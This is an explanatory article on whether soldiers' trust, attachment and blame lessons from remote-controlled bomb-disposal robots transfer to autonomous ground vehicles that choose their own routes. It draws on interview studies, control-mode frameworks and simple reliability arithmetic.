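# Whether trust lessons from teleoperated robots transfer to autonomous ground teammates

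## Who makes the choices: from remote control to a robot that picks its own route

Military ground robots are uncrewed vehicles that soldiers send into places too dangerous for people. For decades their main job was bomb disposal, and a person drove them by remote control. The British Army's Wheelbarrow, which dates from 1972, did this work in Northern Ireland. By 2010 the American company iRobot had more than 3,500 robots with the US military and its allies, most of them for bomb disposal, according to its chief operating officer, Joseph Dyer, in an interview for Scientific American's *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* Soldiers therefore worked with machines whose every move a human chose, and from them learned when to rely on a robot, how it feels to lose one and whom to blame for an accident.

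Engineers now build ground vehicles that find their own way across country. Some are meant as robotic wingmen, uncrewed vehicles that move and fight alongside a crewed vehicle or a squad. Whether the trust lessons from teleoperated robots hold for them depends a good deal on which choices the machine now makes instead of the human.

### A bomb-disposal robot at work

The US forces' Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II, which the trade press still called remote-controlled in 2026, is a typical teleoperated robot. It weighs 156 pounds, carries a thermal camera and streams live video over its radio, according to *Ft. Leonard Wood Robotics University develops new robot* (Campbell, 2019). A technician at the Robotics University says that almost every new robot comes with a PlayStation or Xbox controller. *Army chooses Teledyne FLIR for remotely operated bomb-disposal robots*, in Military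 & Aerospace Electronics, describes an arm with five degrees of freedom (independent ways to bend or turn) and a wrist joint that lets the gripper and its camera point down at a raised surface.

On a typical job, troops find a suspicious object and call the specialists. The operator stands out of blast range with a controller and a screen. She drives the robot forward, stops it, turns the camera, raises the arm, and closes the gripper on a wire. Between commands the robot does nothing. Dyer told Scientific American that if the radio link drops, somebody has to walk out and get the robot, which defeats the purpose of sending it.

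The operator makes all these choices on poor information. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a "keyhole" effect: the camera shows only a slice of the scene, and the operator has to remember the rest. Experienced bomb-disposal operators complained that flat black-and-white video made small objects hard to handle in bright sun and shadow. In the ruins of the World Trade Center, a robot got stuck on a metal rod, and its operator could not tell from the video why it had stopped. When the lag between command and response passes about a second, operators stop steering continuously and instead move the robot a little, then wait to see the result. Field studies of ground robots in rescue work and urban military settings also found only 6 to 20 hours of use between failures.

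### Four control modes

Saying that a robot "chooses" a route means only that its software, not a person, selected it. A moving ground robot needs a goal, a route, a speed and an action. The action is what it does when it arrives or encounters something, such as grip, wait, turn back or fire. A control mode is the way these four choices are divided between human and robot at a given moment.

In teleoperation the human makes all four choices, deciding each movement as it happens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiled a vocabulary with military and industry engineers in 2008, titled *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*. It separates "remote control", where the operator watches the robot directly, from "teleoperation", where she works from its sensors, but the operator makes the choices in both.

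Some robots make a few decisions themselves while the operator still drives with a joystick. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remote driving over rough ground, describes "safeguarded" teleoperation, in which the robot checks each command and blocks the hazardous ones. Such a robot can reject the operator's route but cannot propose another. In "shared control", the operator gives a direction and the robot works out the steering, so its assessment of where it is safe to go can start to differ from the operator's.

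In waypoint driving, the operator chooses the goal and the outline of the route on a map. NIST defines a waypoint as an intermediate location through which the vehicle must pass, within a given tolerance, on its way to a goal. The robot chooses its own line between the points, and that choice may span centimetres or, if the points lie far apart, whole fields. Usually the operator sets a speed limit and the robot slows down where it must. The operator normally goes back to the joystick for the action at the end of the route.

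Under supervised autonomy, the human sets the goal, watches and can step in, while the robot chooses how to carry out the task. NREC's *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, a Carnegie Mellon system for bomb-disposal robots, works this way while driving. The operator clicks on a target, the robot plans a route and follows it at a speed it chooses, and the operator can take over on the way. The operator still deals with the bomb, though a more capable vehicle might also handle routine actions and call for help only with unusual ones.

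Supervisors make more of the choices in some systems than in others. Chen and colleagues summarise a ten-level scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. At level 4 the computer only makes suggestions, and at level 5 it carries one out if the human approves. At the top level it acts without regard to the human. A robot that drives on unless somebody objects is already past level 5, because the supervisor's silence counts as consent. Feng and colleagues class supervised autonomy as the highest level of teleoperation. That makes sense for an engineer designing the control station, but it hides whether a person picked the route, which matters most for questions of trust and blame.

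NIST defines full autonomy as a vehicle accomplishing its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention while adapting to conditions. The robot chooses its route, speed and actions. A person still sets the goal, but it can be very loose. Under one NIST definition, for example, a robotic wingman moves, stops and shoots when its leader does, unless it has other orders. A vehicle can also operate in two modes at once. In 2010, Dyer held that a human would always stay in the loop for lethal force. A vehicle built on that principle could drive fully autonomously while a person teleoperates its gun.

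### How a learned driving system finds a route

An engineer could try to write the driving rules by hand: treat any step above a certain height as an obstacle, forbid any slope above a certain angle. The trouble is that the same ditch can trap a slow vehicle and let a fast one fly over it, and formulas that capture this across many kinds of ground are hard to derive. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, let the vehicle's own experience supply the answer. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scans the terrain, and software turns the scans into a height map. A neural network reads the map and gives three numbers for each spot $x$: the worst penalty $A$, the speed $\mu$ at which that penalty occurs, and the spread $\sigma$, which fixes how quickly the penalty falls away at other speeds. The cost of crossing the spot at speed $v$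 is then

$$T(x,v) = A(x)\exp\left(-\frac{(v-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma(x)^2}\right).$$

Suppose a ditch has $A = 0.9$, $\mu = 3$ metres per second and $\sigma = 1$. The penalty for crossing it is 0.9 at 3 metres per second but about 0.01 at 6, so jumping becomes the low-penalty option. A planner tests many sequences of acceleration and steering on a model of the vehicle, adds up the penalties for each, and turns a sequence with a low total into throttle and steering commands. In the team's tests, this method cut detours by 75%.

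The network learned its three numbers from practice runs. The vehicle crossed the same ground repeatedly at different speeds while instruments recorded how far it tipped, how long it took and how much energy it used. Software fitted a curve to those records, and the network learned to predict the curve from the shape of the ground, without anyone writing a rule about ditches. Zhao and colleagues still decided what counts as bad, giving rollover risk a weight of 0.8 and time and energy 0.1 each. The weighted sum does not account for dangers such as mines.

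A robot can also learn to make the larger decision of which track to take across a valley. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) combines satellite images, aerial lidar and maps to predict where a vehicle can go and which route suits a given goal. Relying on hand-labelling is unrealistic because detailed labels of passable ground do not exist at scale. On a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled research robot, the planner produced routes within 5.5% of the length of a human baseline.

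### Trust, reliance, attachment, blame and responsibility

Trust is a person's expectation that the robot will do what is needed when the person would be harmed if it did not. An infantryman walking behind a mine-clearing robot must decide whether to trust it, but a visitor watching from behind a fence only has an opinion of it, because its failure would not hurt him. Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude, as defined here, or an intention to act. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, treats the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk.

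Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the robot in autonomous mode. A vehicle commander may have little trust in the robot's driving and still rely on it all afternoon because she is busy with other tasks. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject what it can do. Avoiding both takes calibration, which means matching trust to the robot's reliability in that situation. Lee and See also argue that trust guides reliance when it is impractical to understand the machine completely, as seems clearly true of a driving system whose rules nobody wrote.

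Attachment is an emotional bond that makes losing a robot matter beyond the loss of equipment. Attachment and reliance can each exist without the other. For example, a crew may use a winch every day and feel nothing when it breaks, but miss a robot that broke down every week. A related idea is self-extension, an operator's sense that the robot is part of her own body or personality. The University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that some bomb-disposal operators described this to the researcher Julie Carpenter.

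Blame is the judgement people actually make about who or what is at fault for a harm. People can blame a robot they are fond of. A soldier who painted a name on a robot's hull may still be quick to blame it for driving itself into a river.

Responsibility concerns who ought to answer for the harm, morally or legally, which may differ from whom people blame. Suppose a robot swerves into a bystander and the platoon blames the operator, who was holding the controller. If the workshop had returned the robot knowing that its steering was faulty, much of the responsibility lies with the workshop. A survey can measure blame but can't settle responsibility, which requires an argument about duties, knowledge and control.

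### The left track

A lieutenant wants to see what is behind a farmhouse and orders a robot across the field in front of it. Halfway over, the track forks. The robot takes the left branch, and a buried mine destroys it. The wreck looks the same whichever control mode the robot was in. The choices behind it do not:

| Choice | Teleoperation | Waypoint driving | Supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
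| Cross the field to the farmhouse | Lieutenant | Lieutenant | Lieutenant |
| Take the left track | Operator, at the fork | Operator, earlier, on the map | Robot |
| Speed and exact line | Operator | Robot, under the operator's speed limit | Robot |
| Keep going | Operator, moment by moment | Operator, by not halting it | Operator, by not stepping in |

With teleoperation there is little to puzzle over. The operator looked at two tracks through a poor camera and picked one.

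In waypoint driving, the operator also picked the track, perhaps ten minutes earlier and from an old aerial photograph. But the robot chose its exact path along the track, and a path half a metre to the right might have missed the mine. The loss therefore depended on both choices. How much the robot decides also depends on where the operator places her waypoints. If she had marked only the farmhouse, the robot would have chosen which way to go at the fork, even though she would have used the same screen and button.

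Under supervised autonomy, the software scored both branches and gave the left one the better score, possibly because it was smoother. If the planned route appeared on the operator's screen, she had a few seconds to object but no particular reason to. Most of the human choices were made earlier, by the engineers who decided what the score should measure, the people who selected the training ground, and the officers who accepted the vehicle for this kind of task. Under full autonomy, the last row of the table would change as well, since nobody would be watching at the fork.

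### When a lesson transfers

A lesson from remote control transfers if the cause behind it is still present when the robot makes its own choices. Two engineering lessons illustrate this test.

Operators learned that a robot that loses its radio link is stuck until somebody fetches it, because it cannot move without commands. Dyer told Scientific American that the remedy is to program the robot to drive itself back to the last place where it had a signal. The lesson no longer applies to a robot that can do this reliably.

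Operators also learned not to judge a slope from the camera picture. Chen and colleagues report accidents at Sandia National Laboratories in which operators mistook evenly slanting ground for level and found out when the vehicle rolled over. A robot that measures its own tilt does not steer by that picture, so the lesson no longer applies to steering. But the supervisor who decides whether to step in may be looking at the same picture, so the lesson still transfers to her job.

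Applying the test requires knowing why a lesson held for remote-controlled robots. This is often the hard part, because experience with those robots shows what soldiers did and felt more clearly than why. A lesson that fails the test may still hold for autonomous robots for a different reason, but the evidence for that has to come from robots that make their own choices.

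## What bomb-disposal operators trusted and felt

The fullest account of how soldiers regard teleoperated ground robots is *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter's (2013) doctoral dissertation. In 2011, she interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they worked with every day. Newspapers had already run stories about soldiers bonding with their robots, and she wanted to know what these feelings consisted of and whether they affected operators' decisions during a job.

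### How the study worked

Twenty-two men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, took part in Carpenter's study. Fifteen served in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marines, for 13 years on average. Carpenter advertised on Facebook and LinkedIn and posted fliers near bases, but recruiting through other participants worked best. Each participant received $35 for a session of about an hour, in a coffee shop or over Skype. They answered a questionnaire and then twelve open questions, such as how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. Carpenter asked them to define a robot at the start and again at the end, after they had had time to think about it.

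Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student separately labelled each answer in the transcripts, compared their labels and grouped them into themes. They began with 38 labels, based on earlier research on human-robot teams, and revised them as they read. Two serving members of the bomb-disposal community then checked the findings. One of them, a team leader called Jeremy (all the names are pseudonyms), had said that "you always have problems" with robots, and he asked Carpenter to change "always" to "can".

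The recruiting notices excluded people who had worked only with drones or fully autonomous robots, so everyone in the sample knew robots as machines that a person drives. These robots did little by themselves, although Carpenter calls them semiautonomous. Wade, an Army sergeant, mentioned presets that fold the arm away or put the robot into a search posture, but a person had to select each one.

### What operators distrusted

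Sarah, an Army specialist, told Carpenter about jobs that went well until the radio link dropped for two or three seconds. When the picture came back, she no longer knew which way the robot was facing. She had learned to take a breath, stop, turn the cameras and start again. Mino, an Air Force sergeant, remembered batteries that died just as the robot was ready, and a robot that swerved out of control and hit the wall. Aaron's robots would sometimes start spinning in circles on the way to a bomb. When asked if he had any idea why, he said, "It just happens to robots occasionally." He said that if his team felt anything towards the robot, it was mostly anger and frustration.

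An operator can learn from some of these failures. If the link tends to drop behind thick walls, she can keep the robot away from them or plan to go in on foot. Her trust then varies with the situation, as calibration requires. But if the robot spins for no known reason, she learns only to expect less of it everywhere.

Operators used the robots even when they had little trust in them. Their reliance depended as much on the alternative as on the robot. Jeremy had seen firing lines tangle around a robot until somebody had to walk down and recover it. He still liked robots a lot, because without one he would have had to walk towards the bomb himself in a protective suit. Others taped tools to the gripper when the robot could not do the job as built.

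Simon, a long-serving Marine, told Carpenter that a robot is no good if its operator is no good, and that an operator who doesn't know the robot's limits is in trouble. David, an Army sergeant, thought even the best robot in the world would be useless without a trained operator. So when they trusted a robot, they were partly trusting its operator.

Operators' trust in one another was quite different from their trust in robots. Before approaching a device, a technician talked the plan through with the team, and afterwards they reviewed the job together, with a good deal of joking. Leon, in the Navy, deferred to colleagues who knew a particular kind of ordnance better than he did. Simon considered anybody wearing a bomb-disposal patch family. Carpenter found little of this in what operators said about robots. Some talked to a robot as they might to a person or a pet, but in her account they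 did not judge its abilities as they would a person's.

### A tool, a pair of hands, a mascot

In Carpenter's interpretation, all 23 operators defined a robot as a tool, a machine or some kind of mechanical device. Leon's entire definition was "A tool." Hector, an Army sergeant, added that a robot "doesn't make its own decisions". But Jed, a senior Navy technician, also said that it was not like a hammer or a wrench, and many of the others described it in ways people don't describe ordinary tools.

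Operators often spoke of the robot as an extension of themselves. David called it "an extension of my hands". Jed's ideal robot was a full avatar with all his own abilities, which he could send to the bomb in his place. Simon said that a robot also takes on its operator's personality after a while, and that other people can recognise the operator's attitudes from how the robot works. He granted that operators said this partly as a joke, but it may well be true, since the operator chooses every movement and a hasty operator's robot will move hastily. Carpenter connects this with the consumer researcher Russell Belk's idea that people extend their sense of self into things they control.

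Other robots were more like mascots or companions. Wade named his robot Fido and looked after it as he did his team, keeping it clean, charged and safely stored. He had a practical reason: "if something happened to the robot, well then, it was your turn". Brady, an Army sergeant, called his robot Elly and coaxed it with "C'mon honey" while he used it to take bombs apart. Connor's team slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the aisle, and the most junior man named it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle with.

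The names are weak evidence of attachment. People also name cars, tanks and rifles, as Carpenter points out, though her interviewees talked this way only about robots and not about their other bomb-disposal tools. They often laughed as they told these stories, and several dismissed the idea of being attached to a robot. The story of Danielle is mostly about loneliness. Naming depended on the team. Jed recalled that a younger, more prankish team named some of its robots, while with an older one the subject never came up.

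Jed explained his affection by saying that the robot had done work that could have killed him, and that he had watched it moving "on its own or seemingly on its own". Somebody was driving it, but the robot can look independent to a team leader watching a junior colleague drive, while the driver may feel it as an extension of her hands. Carpenter's sample was too small to compare subgroups, so the interviews don't show whether drivers and onlookers formed the same kind of bond.

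### Losing a robot

Jed told Carpenter that when a bomb destroyed one of his robots, he was angry because the team had lost a capability and he was one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy about the robot, a "poor little fella" that had "given its life to save you", and happy that it had been the robot and not one of them. Ben, of the Air Force, described a sense of loss too, though nowhere close to what he would feel if a friend were wounded. The day after one of Ben's friends lost a robot to a bomb, a sign reading "Why did you kill me? Why?" appeared outside with the friend's name on it.

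That sign is the closest thing in the interviews to the robot funerals reported in the press. Stories of soldiers burying a robot with honours may be accurate, but they are anecdotes, and Carpenter treats the earlier press accounts of attachment the same way. A reporter hears about a ceremony because it is unusual, and nobody counts the wrecked robots that went back to the workshop without one. It is also unclear from such stories whether the soldiers were grieving, joking or both. Ben's friends were plainly joking, but Ben took the loss to be real.

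Carpenter's interviewees reported that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. Rashad, an Army sergeant, said they used robots "because they're expendable". When Carpenter asked Brady whether he had ever been reluctant to send a robot that might blow up, he replied "yes and no". He would always send a robot rather than a person, and he didn't expect to miss a specific one, because the unit had spares. But each robot had quirks, such as looser or tighter controls, and if he lost one after four months he would have to learn another.

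Brady was weighing a robot against a human being, as Carpenter notes, and that choice is easy. The interviews contain much less about harder choices, such as whether an operator would hold back a familiar robot when a spare was available, or skip a second look at a device to bring the robot home. The interviews also depend on operators knowing their own motives. Marcus, an Air Force sergeant, said that technicians "overly compartmentalize" and that he tended to feel the stress only afterwards. If someone who is good at putting feelings aside says they never affected his decisions, he may be right, or he may not have noticed their effect.

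### The Robot Accommodation Dilemma

Carpenter calls this set of reactions the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". Operators valued the robot as a critical tool but constantly had to keep its limits in mind, so they felt both appreciation and irritation. They also defined it as a machine while treating it as part of themselves, an animal, a person, or something they had no category for. Jed could call the same robot "just a machine" and a poor little fella within a minute. Carpenter uses "accommodation" to mean the way operators managed these contradictions.

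The name covers two tensions that can occur separately. The first comes from unreliable equipment, and better radios and batteries would ease it. The second concerns how people classify a thing that moves, travels with them and takes risks in their place, and a perfectly reliable robot might strengthen it. The interviewees joked about the robot, washed it down and sent it out again. Few of them sound torn, so "dilemma" also seems too strong a word for what most of them described.

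### Reputation and the old, trusted robot

Distrust of a robot can put its operator in danger. *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?* (Yagoda, 2013), a dissertation on why people use or avoid robots, opens with the experience of Timothy Johns, a US Navy bomb technician in Baquba, Iraq. Johns walked into a house to look at a suspected bomb and found two pipe bombs under the stairs. As he turned to leave, the device exploded. Asked why he had not used the robot, he said that people had already been walking around in the area and that the robot's reliability was "sporadic inside compounds and buildings". His distrust was specific to a kind of place and may have been accurate, but it was part of why he approached the bomb himself.

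In *Technology Trust*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, Anderson and Mun (2019) studied what makes people like Johns accept equipment. They informally interviewed a small group of serving personnel and veterans whose equipment could badly hurt them if it failed. In their slides for the study, they identify the group as bomb-disposal technicians and list four themes. Hands-on experience was critical for trust. The equipment's reputation in the team mattered as much as a technician's own experience with it. Technicians preferred simple equipment with only the features the mission needed. They rejected new systems in favour of older ones they trusted more.

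The evidence for these themes is thin. Anderson and Mun do not say how many people they interviewed, and they note a possible bias because several of them had suffered significant injuries when technology failed. The last two themes are also hard to separate, because older equipment tends to be simpler and people have had longer to learn its faults.

This kind of experience is slow and dangerous to acquire, so Anderson and Mun propose a score that could partly replace it. Like the Marine Corps fitness test, it would give separate marks out of 100, in this case for a system's hardware, algorithms and links. The score would give the system a reputation before operators had used it, and Yagoda's main experiment gives some idea of what effect such a reputation might have.

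She showed 329 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, profiles of six real ground robots. Each profile included a star rating, supposedly from experienced operators, which stood for low, medium or high trust. It also stated whether the operation was dangerous. Participants judged each robot on six tasks, three that suited it and three that did not. The FirstLook, a small robot, counted as suitable for searching a tunnel and unsuitable for untying a hostage. Yagoda then combined the ratings of effectiveness, usefulness, ease of use and willingness to use the robot into one score, and averaged it for each group:

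| Robot and operator rating | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, high trust | 339 | 330 |
| Suitable, low trust | 304 | 267 |
| Unsuitable, high trust | 259 | 263 |
| Unsuitable, low trust | 240 | 156 |

Danger lowered the scores of robots with a poor rating, most of all those that could not do the job, but made almost no difference for robots with a good rating. In dangerous operations, a suitable robot with a poor rating (267) scored no higher, within the margin of error, than an unsuitable robot with a good one (263). Yagoda concludes that people are just as likely to use an "old reliable" robot that lacks the capabilities for the task.

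That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Each participant saw only one level of trust and one level of danger, so nobody chose between the two robots, and the comparison is between different groups of people. The participants were not soldiers, were in no physical danger, and each earned 80 cents for about 35 minutes. Even the robots' suitability was based on the opinions of 50 earlier Mechanical Turk workers. Because "trust" consisted of stars on a profile, the experiment is best read as a test of reputation. That reading fits what the Naval Postgraduate School's technicians said, and it also suggests that a good reputation may lead people to send a robot on tasks it cannot do.

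### What technicians told the manufacturers

Omar, another bomb-disposal technician Carpenter interviewed, met engineers from the companies that build the robots at exercises, where they asked what he would think if a robot did this or that. He said technicians like having some autonomous functions, but none that start without their direction. For example, he thought it was great that a robot could set itself upright after flipping over, but said "I don't want it to do it" if he had not told it to.

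Omar's complaint makes sense near a bomb. A robot lying on its side may have its arm against the device or a wire around its track, and the operator may know this when the software has not detected it. Of the technicians' comments, his is the most relevant to robots that choose their own actions, but it is one man's view of one function, on a job where a few centimetres matter.

Most of the other requests were for a machine that would carry out the operator's intentions better. Carpenter's interviewees wanted grippers more like human hands, and sound and video good enough to serve as their own eyes and ears. Jeremy complained that an early model was too bulky and slow for Iraq. Chen and colleagues collected similar complaints about flat black-and-white video. None of the operators Carpenter quotes asked for a robot that would pick its own route, which is unsurprising because every robot they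 used needed a driver.

### Gaps in the evidence

Carpenter's interviewees were describing past events, some of them years old, and she could not watch them at work. People remember malfunctions, such as a robot spinning in circles, better than routine runs. Some participants may also have guessed what interested her, because her notices mentioned human-robot teamwork. Aaron brought up "emotional relations with robots" himself while complaining about breakdowns. Knowing the topic could encourage people to tell affectionate stories, though professional pride could lead them to deny any affection, and we cannot tell from the interviews which effect was stronger.

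Carpenter's study had 23 participants, many of them referred by others in the study. They can't represent the whole profession, and Carpenter does not claim that they do. She also describes patterns without giving counts. For example, she reports that participants often described the robot as an extension of themselves, but not how many did.

The larger gap is that none of these studies compares control modes. If operators do grow attached to the robots they drive, the cause could be the driving, but it could also be shared danger, months of maintenance or boredom. A study in which every robot is teleoperated cannot separate these causes.

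*Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021), a later paper with the same title, describes an experiment that would make such a comparison. Each participant would answer questions about a tethered, a remote-controlled and an autonomous system, and the researchers would repeat the survey after field testing. The paper gives the design but no results. It acknowledges that participants might rate a control mode according to whether they like the particular machine that comes with it. Because the survey questions are about whether technicians intend to use a system, the experiment would not measure their reliance on it in the field.

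### The lessons usually drawn

The usual lessons from the bomb-disposal experience are these:

1. Operators trust a robot that works, and lose confidence in one that drops its radio link or moves for no reason they can find.
2. Hands-on practice teaches operators a robot's limits, and so when to rely on it.
3. A robot's reputation in the team counts for as much as an operator's own experience with it.
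4. Technicians prefer simple, familiar robots to newer and more capable ones.
5. A robot should not act until its operator tells it to.
6. Operators come to feel that the robot is part of them, and colleagues can recognise them in the way it moves.
7. Affection grows with time and shared danger, but it does not stop anyone from sending the robot to a bomb.
8. A robot is only as good as its operator, so when a job goes badly, the operator's skill is the first thing to question.

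## What trust is placed in when the robot chooses

A team leader who sends a teleoperated robot to look behind a wall is trusting the machine, the radio link and the driver. When the robot picks its own route, the leader is trusting its software's choices instead of the driver's. The team then has to find out how good those choices are, because it can't judge them from its experience with drivers.

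### Machine, link and driver

Suppose the machine gets through 95 jobs in 100 without breaking down. When it does, the radio link holds 90% of the time, and when both work, the driver avoids a serious mistake 95% of the time. The chance of success is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81.$$

The figures are invented, but they show how nearly one job in five can fail even though no single part fails more than one time in ten. Each percentage counts only the jobs on which the earlier parts worked, because failures tend to occur together. For example, a driver makes more mistakes when the picture keeps freezing.

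A robot that chooses its own route and chooses well only 90% of the time is a worse driver than the human. But if it can finish the job without a radio link, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. This is higher than the human's chance because the job no longer depends on the radio. A supervisor who would catch half of the robot's bad choices, but can step in only while the link is up, raises the chance of success to about 0.90.

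What operators learned about flat batteries and broken tracks still applies when the robot chooses. Their complaints about lost links matter less, since the link is now needed mainly to stop the robot when it has chosen badly. The robot's driving no longer depends on the operator's skill. A skilled operator cannot raise the robot's 90% success rate, but she can catch more of its mistakes, which takes a different skill from steering. Hands-on practice still helps if it shows her where the robot chooses badly, not just how to steer it.

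The grounds for trust also change. Lee and See sort them into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). A team leader can judge a driver on all three because he has worked with her for months and can ask why she turned left. With a learned planner, he can see the performance, but the process is inside a neural network he can't easily interpret, and he has only the manufacturer's word for the purpose. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) points out that people who rely on a technology also trust its supplier. Some of the trust once placed in the driver is therefore now placed in engineers the platoon has never met.

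### Overtrust and undertrust

Trust is poorly calibrated when it exceeds what the robot can do (overtrust) or falls short of it (undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust). They illustrate overreliance with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

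Undertrust is harder to prove. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in dangerous situations. They may have been right, but without a combat record there is no way to check. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites a survey in which soldiers who direct air strikes tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, though other military personnel dispute this finding. Those drones also had human pilots, so some of the reluctance about uncrewed machines may have nothing to do with whether a human or the machine makes the choices.

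A commander who has one level of trust for the whole robot can trust it too little in some conditions and too much in others. Suppose the robot chooses well 99% of the time on tracks and 80% of the time in long grass, but she expects 90% everywhere. She will watch it too closely on tracks and not closely enough in the grass. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust follows such differences between functions and from moment to moment. Hancock and colleagues note that a team that knows which obstacles give a robot trouble can save its attention for those places.

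Bomb-disposal technicians knew some of this, for instance that a certain robot was unreliable inside buildings, but a new user of an autonomous robot does not. According to *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023), people often expect a machine to work perfectly at first, and when it makes an error they go straight from trusting it too much to trusting it too little.

### When to let the robot choose

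Knowing how often the robot errs does not settle whether to let it choose, because manual driving has costs of its own. A simple rule is to delegate when the robot's expected loss is below that of manual driving plus the cost of the operator's attention and exposure:

$$p_R L < p_H L + A + E.$$

Here $p_R$ is the chance that a run ends in a loss when the robot chooses, $p_H$ is the same chance when a human drives, and $L$ is the size of the loss. $A$ is the cost of the attention that driving takes and $E$ the cost of the danger it puts the operator in. Dividing by $L$ gives the highest failure rate the commander should accept:

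$$p_R < p_H + \frac{A+E}{L}.$$

If a commander counts the loss of a robot as 100 points, a human driver who loses it on 1% of runs in an empty field has an expected loss of 1 point. Driving also occupies her for twenty minutes, which he counts as a loss of 1.5 points, and keeps her close to the front, which he counts as 1 more. The total expected loss from manual driving is 3.5 points. For a robot that fails on 3% of runs, the expected loss is 3 points, so he should let it choose, even though it is three times as likely as she is to wreck it.

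If people are beside the track and a failure loses 1,000 points, manual driving becomes the better choice, because the robot's expected loss rises to 30 points against 12.5 for manual driving. As the stakes rise, attention and exposure matter less, and the robot has to be nearly as good as the driver. But if the field is empty and the operator would have to drive under fire, which adds 20 points to the expected loss of manual driving, the commander should accept a robot that fails on up to 22.5% of runs. Bomb-disposal technicians reasoned in much the same way when they sent an unreliable robot because they would otherwise have had to walk to the bomb.

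$A$ and $E$ should include only what delegation actually saves. An operator who has to watch the screen the whole time saves little attention, and a U.S. Air Force document lists extra mental workload among the known problems of automation. Keeping control can also be a mistake, since drivers who distrust an automated car may do so even when the automation would be safer (Kraus et al., 2019, *The More You Know*).

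The rule is about reliance, so a commander can apply it to a robot she does not much trust. Devitt (2018) suggests treating this kind of reliance as a measure of risk aversion. The rule accounts poorly for who bears the loss. The operator is exposed, but the loss may fall on villagers, and a commander who values her own soldiers' safety highly enough can justify delegating almost anything.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, would leave such judgements to people. In their example, a robot is watching a target building when a civilian needs help to evacuate, and it should pass the decision to a human teammate. They also note that when trust is too low for a task, the team can take back some control instead of trying to raise trust.

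### How many clean runs are enough

The rule needs a value for $p_R$, and the obvious way to get one is to send the robot out many times and count failures. Suppose it completes $n$ runs without any. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A robot worse than the bound would produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty. Twenty clean runs, which would impress most platoons, give a bound of about 14%.

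For the three situations above, the exact formula gives these numbers:

| Situation | Loss from a failure | Attention and exposure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 100 | 2.5 | 3.5% | 85 |
| People beside the track | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.25% | 239 |
| Operator under fire | 100 | 21.5 | 22.5% | 12 |

A robot with a true failure rate of 3% is good enough for the empty field, but it would usually fail this test, because it has only about a one in thirteen chance of completing 85 runs without a failure. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need about 135 runs. They cannot restart the count after each failure, because even a poor robot will eventually complete many runs in a row without failing.

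The count is valid only under certain assumptions:

- The test runs are a fair sample of the runs to come, with the same mix of ground, weather and enemy action.
- Each run is independent of the others, so that it adds new information.
- The failure rate stays the same throughout, during the test and afterwards.
- Testers count every failure, including those that a supervisor prevented.

Supervised autonomy makes it easy to break the last of these. If the operator takes the joystick just before the robot drives into a river, the log may show a completed run even though the robot, judged on its own, failed.

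### Why learned behaviour breaks the count

No field test meets these assumptions perfectly, even for a winch. But a winch that has lifted a load 200 times will probably lift a similar load tomorrow, and an engineer can say what would make it fail. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly contrasts machine-learning systems with older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which follow rules that programmers wrote. The older systems have caused tragic accidents, but engineers could trace why. A machine-learning system's behaviour can't be reliably predicted outside the conditions it was trained on.

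Such a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use is called distribution shift. For example, a planner that works from a lidar height map, like the one that learned when to jump ditches, can miss a ditch filled with snow, because the lidar measures the snow's surface and the map shows flat ground. A human driver might misjudge the snow too, but she would know that it is winter. If the robot fails on 30% of runs over snow, and a third of its winter runs cross snow, its winter failure rate is at least 10%. Testers could not have learned this from 85 summer runs without a failure.

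David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon, makes this point in an Increment interview, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* He says engineers are good at building systems that work reliably in a particular context, but these systems are not necessarily good at recognising that the context has changed. He also warns that enemies can fool a system by altering what it senses, as people have done to driverless cars by sticking tape on a stop sign. An enemy who finds that a certain pile of brush stops the robot will put one on every track, and later runs will no longer resemble the ones the testers saw.

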